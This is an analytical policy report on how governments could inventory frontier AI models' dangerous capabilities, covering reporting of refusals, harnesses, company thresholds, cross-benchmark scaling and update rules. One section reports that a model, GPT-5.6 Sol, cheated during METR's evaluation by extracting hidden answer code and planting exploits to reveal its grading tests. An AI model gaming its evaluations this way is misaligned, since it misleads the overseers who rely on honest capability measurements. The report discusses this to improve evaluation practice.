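Reporting on individual tests was weaker than those totals suggest. For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and their grades involved some judgement, though they sent the grades to the companies for comment. The reports came out before the standard, so the scores are a poor guide to what developers publish today.

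The omissions change what a reader would conclude. All three reports included versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. In OpenAI's format, o3 appeared to be no better at virology than o1, probably because the test was too easy to show a difference between them.

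Gemini's report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is far more useful to the official with the pathogen case than the one with earlier models. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test exaggerates the model's advantage.

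### Refusals and cheating

A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities can depend heavily on how the testers count refusals. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so it corrects their scores for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its score is 32% if refusals count as wrong answers, 80% if the testers leave them out, and 92% if they assume the model would have answered every refused question correctly. Leaving refusals out is reasonable only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest, and a model is likely to refuse the most dangerous ones. An inventory entry should give the number of refusals, right answers and wrong answers so that readers can calculate all three scores.

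Cheating caused an even larger spread in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

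| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would give GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of almost seven working weeks.

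METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and an inventory that recorded only one of them would be misleading. The usual rule may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success is too generous, because a model that finds the answers has not shown that it can write the software. The cheating probably deserves its own entry, since a model that breaks into the hidden parts of its test has shown some skill at hacking. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the underlying code and data along with their test results, which would let an agency recount the attempts under a different rule.

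METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An entry that put METR's conclusion next to "11.3 hours" would wrongly suggest that the conclusion followed from that figure, so the conclusion field should list all the evidence METR used.

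An inventory should also show who ran the test and on what terms. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that an inventory could use. They range from AL1, where evaluators can do little more than send the model prompts, to AL3, where they have full access to its inner workings.

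### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it each task, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the same model scores 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, does not test anything dangerous, but a hacking or biology test that takes many steps could be just as sensitive to the harness.

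ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, preserving the model's private reasoning between moves and condensing long histories instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but almost all of the gap remains when both harnesses use the maximum setting. Astra then scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

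OpenAI had already complained about the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings it uses in its own products.

Quoting a score without naming its harness can easily lead to a false comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement on the same harness was eightfold rather than thirteenfold. OpenAI also warns, in an August update on GPT-5.6, that scores from its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

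ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, and an inventory should do the same. A common harness with a fixed budget is better for comparing models, but the best available harness is better for judging danger because a serious attacker would use it. In its shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

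Developers also have different incentives on the two kinds of test. OpenAI wanted ARC Prize to use the settings that got the best results from its models, because a high score on puzzles is good publicity. On a test of weapons knowledge, a developer would prefer a low score, so it has little reason to complain that a plain harness held its model back. The inventory's keeper would have to require the stronger harness.

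### A public list of testing choices

Many of these decisions look technical but depend partly on values. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted refusals as successes. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability but more likely to report one the model does not have. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but she objects that the report does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision and that nothing requires OpenAI to make that distinction.

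She proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a standard public list of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make such a judgement. The list could follow the stages in the EU's Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it, but the AI Office would not tell them what to decide. The office could then see which companies regularly made unusual choices, and challenge them. Martino Lena thinks the office could write a first version of the list from existing public documents.

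Under STREAM, a careful developer would disclose how it handled refusals, but could do so in its own words and anywhere in a long report. The proposal would improve capability entries by using a standard list, which would put the answer in the same place for every company. An official could then find, in a few minutes, every developer that counted refusals as failures, and treat their low scores with suspicion.

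Some of the choices she wants on the list belong elsewhere in an inventory because they don't affect what a test showed about a capability. Two of these are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. People would also find it hard to agree on which choices depend on values. For example, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens has a good technical purpose but also makes models look weaker than they are. The list should include any choice that could change the conclusion, whether or not anyone regards it as a value judgement.

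The larger weakness is that the taxonomy would show which choice a developer made but not how it affected the result. If METR had published only "we count cheating as failure" and a figure of 11.3 hours, readers would not have known that another rule gave more than 270 hours. When a developer has the data to calculate the result under another reasonable rule, it should have to report that result too. For refusals and cheating, this would take little more than a recount. Running a test again with another harness can be expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra, for example, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. An inventory could therefore require reruns only for tests that a developer relies on to rule out a capability.

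## Comparing capabilities across developers

The official with the pathogen case would struggle to compare models from different companies even if every test were perfectly documented, because each company sorts its results into its own levels. One company may report that its model has reached "CB-1" and another that its model is "High". Those two levels are fairly close, but most levels from different companies are not.

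### Each company's own scale

The levels come from the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, which required stricter protection against misuse and theft once a model passed a certain level. Such a level marks the point where a company changes its own behaviour, and it was not designed for comparing models from different companies.

The table paraphrases the main levels for weapons and hacking in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The wording for CB-1 follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, and that for CB-2 follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to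 companies' terms.

| Level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team that lacks world-leading specialists | Develop a novel chemical or biological weapon from start to finish |
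| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Experts, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological one without human help |
| Google DeepMind, first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
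| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | Any attacker | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Any attacker | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind, first level for hacking | Any attacker | Cause additional harm on a severe scale through high-impact attacks |

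Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High in biology are the closest match, since both concern people with modest training and weapons that already exist. But OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021, and the same help would look smaller compared with the free chatbots and search tools of 2026. DeepMind's levels depend on how much extra harm the company expects, so its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack could affect the result even if two companies agreed on what a model can do.

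Two of this year's classifications can't be compared directly because one concerns hacking and the other weapons. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the top of its scale. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, which puts it one step up Anthropic's scale. Astra may be the more dangerous model, but these labels are no evidence of that. OpenAI's rating of Astra in biology would be more useful to the official. If it were High, she would know that both companies think their models could help a novice with a known weapon, though not which model would help more.

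Even "reached" is ambiguous. Anthropic says it treats Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the capability. A company can do that because its tests showed the capability or because they failed to rule it out. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that Anthropic's decision to turn on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 also did not simply follow from its threshold. This caution is sensible, but it means that a "yes" can be a precaution.

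A "no" can cover an even wider range of capability. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An inventory with one column for CB-2 would list the same "no" for Mythos 5 as for a model far below the threshold.

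Anthropic had also just revised its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026, in the fourth version of its policy to take effect that year. According to ConductAtlas, the old wording centred on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording centres on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout a novel weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a larger change, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace those specialists. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold. An inventory therefore needs to record the policy version beside each classification, so that readers can see that a "no" from April and a "no" from June were based on different thresholds.

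The LessWrong post proposes warning levels, set in advance and triggered by partial evidence, between the existing thresholds. These would help outsiders follow decisions about models in the grey area, such as Mythos 5. But if each company invented its own levels, outsiders still couldn't compare companies.

### Coverage and depth

An inventory can avoid translating between companies' capability scales by covering the same fixed list of dangerous tasks for every developer. It can then describe what is known about a model with two measures. Coverage is the share of tasks for which there is adequate evidence that the model can or cannot do them. Depth is the highest level of capability that the evidence supports.

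Coverage can only be judged against the fixed list. A developer could run fifty tests of virology knowledge and appear thorough without testing whether its model can help with laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, favour deriving benchmarks from a breakdown of what an attacker must get right, so that the tests cover all the key elements. A list built that way would also show which elements nobody has tested.

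Depth needs an agreed set of levels. For AI in biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish seven achievements that could serve as a first draft:

1. predicting a molecule's structure or function
2. improving an existing sequence
3. designing a working protein
4. generating a gene or a group of genes
5. generating a sequence the length of a genome
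6. constructing a viable organism
7. producing an organism with hazardous properties

Researchers have reached the sixth step with harmless organisms, using the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested. The steps are ranks, so the gap between the sixth and seventh may be much larger than the gap between the first and second.

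### Ten tasks and two developers

A table of such levels can easily mislead. In a hypothetical table with ten tasks and four levels, level 0 means that good tests found no useful ability. Level 1 means that the model helps about as much as a textbook, level 2 as much as a trained scientist, and level 3 as much as a specialist. Developer A has tested its model on all ten tasks, while Developer B has tested its model on three.

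| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 on each |
| Developer B | 3 | 1 | 0 | Untested |

If a spreadsheet counts the blanks as zeros, A's average is 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 and B's is (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.4. B then appears less than half as dangerous as A, although B has the only model that performs like a specialist at anything.

B's lowest possible average is 0.4. Each of its seven untested tasks could score anywhere from 0 to 3, so its true total is between 4 and 4 + (7 × 3) = 25, and its true average is between 0.4 and 2.5. A's average of 1.0 falls within that range, so nobody can tell from this table which developer's average is higher. An inventory must therefore store "untested" and "tested and absent" as separate values, and anyone who calculates a total must show the range of possible totals.

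Counting blanks as zeros also rewards a developer for not testing. Each new test could only raise B's average or leave it unchanged, so a company that cared about its ranking would stop at three. Leaving the blanks out of the average instead rewards a developer for adding tests it expects its model to fail. B's average over the three tasks it has tested is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, and seven more tests with scores of zero would lower it to 0.4.

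If A's tests only asked textbook questions, a 1 means "at least 1", because the tests could not have detected anything higher. It is safer to treat each combination of task and level as a separate question, answered yes, no or unknown. Ten tasks and three levels above zero make thirty questions. If its tests were that easy, A has answered only the ten questions at level 1. B tested only three tasks but has answered nine questions, if its tests were hard enough to rule out levels 2 and 3 on task 2. At level 3, which matters most, A has answered none of the ten questions and B has answered three.

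### Averages, maxima and weakest steps

An average score is a poor summary of danger even when no tests are missing. Low scores on nine tasks can hide a high score on the tenth. Averaging also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, though nobody has shown that they are equal.

The maximum is better for raising an alarm. A's is 1 and B's is 3, and further testing can only raise a maximum, so B's will be at least 3 whatever its other tests find. But a developer that runs more tests has more chances of finding something alarming, and ranking by maximum would put developers that test more at a disadvantage, so the maximum should always appear next to coverage.

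A single strong result may also matter less than it seems if an attacker has to get through every step. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks an attack into stages, from the number of people with the means and intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and its death toll. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of two stages and a 10% chance at a third. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. A model that made the first two stages certain would raise it only to 10%, while one that raised the third to 50% would bring it to about 41%.

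A weakest-step score is the lowest level across all the tasks that an attack requires. By this measure A scores 1 and B scores 0, so A now looks more dangerous. More testing can only lower a weakest-step score, so B's 0 is final. But the score makes sense only for a user who depends on the model at every step. If B's user already knows how to do task 3, the 0 no longer counts, and the lowest level among B's remaining known steps is 1, with seven steps unknown. An experienced biologist and a novice would therefore need different scores for the same model.

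Evidence on novices suggests that their weakest step is often physical. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues review, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial of 153 people, however, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they made modest progress on intermediate steps. Those models are now well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about what today's models would add. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such studies directly, and want evaluators to report results separately by users' level of expertise. An inventory should do the same. It could give the maximum, the weakest step for a novice, the weakest step for an expert, and coverage, since the order of A and B could change from one figure to another.

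### Linking tests that different models took

Developers rarely run the same tests, so many cells in any grid of capabilities by developer will be empty or hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for putting models on one scale even if they were never given the same test. Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, where two of the five authors work, funded the research.

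The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Models that took more than one test make it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 1. Model X takes only the easier test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 1. Model Y scores 88% on the same test. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, 2 × (C − 1) equals 2, so Y's capability is 2. Y scores 50% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model Z takes only the harder test and scores 73%, which is about σ(1), so its capability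 is 2.5. Z is therefore 1.5 units ahead of X, although they have no test in common. The method also predicts that X would score about 12% on the harder test.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using a computer to search for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those provide too little overlap. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so more than four-fifths were missing. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses a scale that is easier to read. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities.

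This handles missing results much better than counting them as zero, and works well for general ability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation in models' scores on average. But the method gives each model only one number, and Ho and colleagues found that models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

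Those departures from the prediction are often what matters for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Lag* lists the index's benchmark groups as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (which take many actions), knowledge and writing, none of which tests how well a model can help with weapons. The index would probably rank O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models equally, although only the unfiltered one contained knowledge of the hazardous biology. The index is more useful for assessing hacking ability, which draws on general programming skill. Ho and colleagues found that it predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, which come largely from software tasks.

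An inventory could apply the same equation to dangerous tasks alone. Ho and colleagues suggest that people choose their own set of benchmarks, provided that enough models have been tested on overlapping ones. If five developers each ran only private biology tests, the equation could not compare their models. Each would also need to run some shared tests, and these would have to differ in difficulty because an easy test barely separates strong models. On a test with a slope of 2, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 98.2% and a model 2.5 units above scores 99.3%. On a hundred questions, two such models, which are as far apart as Y and Z, would differ by about one correct answer.

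### An index of biological tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. It is the closest thing to a quantified inventory of dangerous capabilities, but it covers specialised biology software rather than chatbots. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) sets out the method.

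The team defined eight categories of tool, including viral vector design, protein engineering, prediction of pathogens' properties and the automation of experiments. It found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. These add up to 1,131, but Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107 without explaining the difference. The team judged that 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities and selected 57 of those for detailed assessment, choosing a mix of tasks, designs and capabilities that someone could misuse. It then assessed each tool's capabilities for misuse, its maturity and its availability, and combined these into one score.

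| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 8 of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5%) were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how easily people can get it, so developers were apparently not restricting the more dangerous tools any more than the rest. The Safety Report also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

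The index shows that a small team can search a whole field, apply one set of criteria to tools from dozens of countries and produce a usable shortlist. It did this for software that the compute thresholds in New York and the EU mostly miss. For the official, though, the published index has a serious gap because it does not name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They take this to be a deliberate precaution against showing attackers which tools to look for. The precaution is probably wise, but it prevents outsiders from checking a score or finding the tool's owner.

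Manlangit and colleagues tried to work around this with Epoch AI's data. They wrote their paper at a hackathon and looked only at protein engineering, but they found that general databases can have gaps. Epoch's general database had only the original version of RFdiffusion, a well-known program for designing proteins, while its specialised protein engineering dataset had three later versions. Neither included ProteinMPNN, another influential tool. An inventory that relied on a general list of models would miss some of the tools the index is meant to find.

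Because the scores combine capability with availability, a very dangerous tool that its developer keeps private could score below a weaker one that anybody can download. That is reasonable for deciding where to act first, but an inventory should record the two separately, since a developer can quickly release a private tool. The 57 tools are also a chosen mix, not a random sample, so we can't conclude that 23% of all 1,131 are dangerous. A red score doesn't replace testing, either. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for closer study, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority ones.

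RAND is building a successor that will track new tools continuously. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools on a common scale, though it says the result will not be a safety certificate.

Separate scores for chatbots and biological tools may understate the risk from using them together. A chatbot that can operate software could run a protein-design program for someone who doesn't know how to use it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that a model and a tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each alone. Testing five leading chatbots with each of the 13 red tools would take 65 sets of tests. To build an inventory, evaluators could first test the strongest chatbot with all 13 tools,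 then test the others only with the tools that proved worrying.

### Attempts at common thresholds

McCaslin and colleagues concluded in 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum's work on thresholds, that companies agree more about biological and chemical weapons than about most other dangers. They gave this as one reason for starting their reporting standard with those weapons. The similarity between CB-1 and OpenAI's High supports their conclusion, but the Forum is a voluntary body, and its members still define their own levels.

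The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has signatories use a common format. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers, describe them in terms of the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Each signatory chooses its own tiers, so one could set its next tier just above its current model and another far beyond, and both would comply. The AI Office sees every signatory's tiers and could place them on one scale, but the Code does not require it to.

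Two Joint Research Centre studies could help, one on identifying high-impact capabilities and the other on the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk, but neither sets levels that companies must use. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. None of these organisations appears to have published a shared scale of dangerous capabilities.

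Developers would agree on shared tests more easily than on shared thresholds. A company that accepts a threshold commits itself to expensive safeguards if a model crosses it, so it has a reason to resist any threshold its next model would cross. Agreeing to a shared test only requires the company to run it and report the score. The keeper of an inventory could choose three tests of different difficulty for each dangerous capability, fix the format and harness, and let companies set their own thresholds. SecureBio's virology test nearly served as a shared test in 2025, but the companies did not all use the same format.

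A small common set of tests would miss some capabilities, and developers would soon learn which ones. Developers should therefore also keep running their own tests and file those results with the shared ones. If a model did much better on its developer's private virology test than its shared scores predicted, the inventory's keeper would know that the common set had missed something.

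## Keeping entries current

Comparisons between developers also depend on the age of their entries. If one company filed its test results last week and another filed them eighteen months ago, the official with the pathogen case could be comparing a current model with one that few people still use.

### Three ways an entry goes out of date

The most obvious reason an entry goes out of date is that the model changes. Developers keep training models after release, connect them to new tools and let them compute for longer on each question. Further training can make an entry wrong within weeks. In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the May checkpoint completed the industrial attack that the April checkpoint had never completed. More computing at run time can have the same effect without any training. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores varied widely with its reasoning setting, so a developer could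 make an entry obsolete by changing the default setting.

An entry can also become wrong because the developer changes how it handles the model. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company could weaken the security around an old model, or give more people access to it, years after release.

The second cause is that a test stops distinguishing the strongest models from one another. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated.

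The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42% of problems across FrontierMath's tiers, and its corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been about 9% on the rest. An inventory should still record the test version beside each score, so that readers don't treat scores from different versions as comparable.

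Tests of dangerous capabilities saturate, as math benchmarks such as FrontierMath do. A developer that used a hard virology test in 2025 to rule out that its model could give expert-level help might find that every new model passes the test in 2027. The 2025 score would still be accurate, but the test would no longer show which of two new models is more dangerous.

Thirdly, an entry can become wrong as outsiders catch up. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a developer releases the leading model and truthfully files that no downloadable model can match it. If the lag is exactly four months, the statement will be wrong for two months if the developer reviews it after six months, and for twenty months if the developer reviews it after two years. The actual lag varies, and general ability is a rough guide to any particular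 danger, so an open model could match a closed one in virology much sooner or much later.

A rival's release can change a developer's legal duties. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than at least one that people can download. If a rival releases a more capable downloadable model, the developer could relax its precautions, and the entry's description of its security could become wrong. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* disregards what people can get only from other AI models when it defines catastrophic risk, so a rival's release does not change what the definition covers.

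### What the update rules require

The existing rules and the main proposal combine a regular interval with some event that requires an earlier update.

| Record | Regular interval | What requires an earlier update |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure statement | Renewal every two years | A transfer of the frontier model's ownership, or a material change to the information in the statement |
| New York's transparency report | None | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
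| New York's safety framework | Review at least once a year | None, but the developer has 30 days to publish a material modification and its reasons |
| EU Code's Model Report | Six months, for a company's most capable models | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks |
| Registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues | Six months, to confirm or correct the entry | A version that exceeds the family's previous best by some margin, such as 20% |

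New York's disclosure statement covers only company details, not models, so its two-year interval is not yet a serious problem. It would become one if the state added questions about models without shortening the interval. Large developers must already send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use more often. Current guidance makes these due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review.

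In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies file quarterly updates, along with a forecast of their activities over the next six months. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates too. They thought that unconditional quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little that their other rules would miss, while yearly updates would leave entries outdated late in the year.

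The EU's six-month rule has three exemptions. A company need not update its report if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model. The second exemption saves the company from updating a report on a model it is about to surpass. However, customers may keep using that model for years, and the six-month rule stops applying to it once it is no longer among the company's most capable. The official would then have an old report on a model that could still help someone make a pathogen.

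### What "substantially modified" leaves to the developer

New York's law does not define "substantially modified" or "material change". Under New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), each large developer sets its own test for "substantially modified" in its safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to write a framework, so they may have no written test.

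Large developers have a reason to keep the criterion vague, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a company fails to follow its own framework. If a developer promised a new report whenever a test score rose by ten percentage points, both it and the attorney general would know exactly when it had broken that promise. The developer would have much more room to argue if it had promised a report after "significant capability gains". A developer can also change its criterion, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

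It is unclear whether connecting a model to a new tool counts as modifying it. If a developer connected a chatbot to software that designs proteins, the model's weights would stay the same, so the developer could plausibly argue that it had not modified the model. California's law would not settle the question, since it uses the same words, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law uses almost the same phrase.

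"Material change" causes less trouble in New York, because it applies only to the company's details. Even so, a developer might reasonably think that a new telephone number for its third contact was immaterial, although an official would need that number if the first two contacts were unavailable.

The EU's Code also relies on the word "materially", but Samwald and colleagues give examples of what should lead to an update, including further training, additional tools, more computing at run time, new uses of the model, and improvements in testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model also counts, even if another company made that model. These examples cover changes to the model and weaknesses in the tests much better than New York's wording does, but they only indirectly cover outsiders catching up.

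The Code's best idea is to make each developer list in advance, in its Model Report, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If a developer wrote that its case depended on the model failing a certain laboratory test, it would clearly have to update the report if the model later passed. The developer still chooses the conditions, but the AI Office can read them beforehand and object to any that are too loose.

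### How often an entry is wrong

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per week, and the developer refreshes the entry every U weeks. The chance that nothing has changed t weeks after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the entry is correct:

(1/U) ∫₀ᵁ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λU)) ÷ (λU)

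The entry is out of date for the rest of the time:

share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λU)) ÷ (λU)

If a change occurs every seven weeks on average, λ is 1/7. With an update every 26 weeks, λU is about 3.71 and e^(−3.71) is about 0.024. The entry is correct for 0.976 ÷ 3.71, or 26%, of the time and out of date for the other 74%. The table compares this with an office address that changes once every five years on average.

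| How often the developer refreshes the entry | Out of date, if it changes every seven weeks | Out of date, if it changes every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 93% | 18% |
| Every six months | 74% | 5% |
| Every quarter | 55% | 2% |
| Every week | 7% | 0.2% |

The seven-week rate is only illustrative. It is close to the median time that a model stays at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, but that median reflects how often the leader changes rather than how often one company's entry does. If changes were random, a median of seven weeks would imply an average of about ten, which would lower the figure for half-yearly updates from 74% to 64%. The formula also counts trivial and important changes equally, so an out-of-date entry might still be useful. Even with these caveats, half-yearly filing is too infrequent to be the main way to track capabilities.

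The official needs several entries to be right at once, so her position is worse than the table suggests. If five companies change their models independently and file at unrelated times, the chance that all five entries are current on a given day is about 0.1% with half-yearly updates and about 70% with weekly updates.

The figures also weaken McKernon and colleagues' case against quarterly filing. Moving from half-yearly to quarterly updates cuts the time entries are out of date from 74% to 55%, a worthwhile gain unless their 20% rule already catches the important changes. That rule might catch a larger model, but without required tests it would often miss a new dangerous capability.

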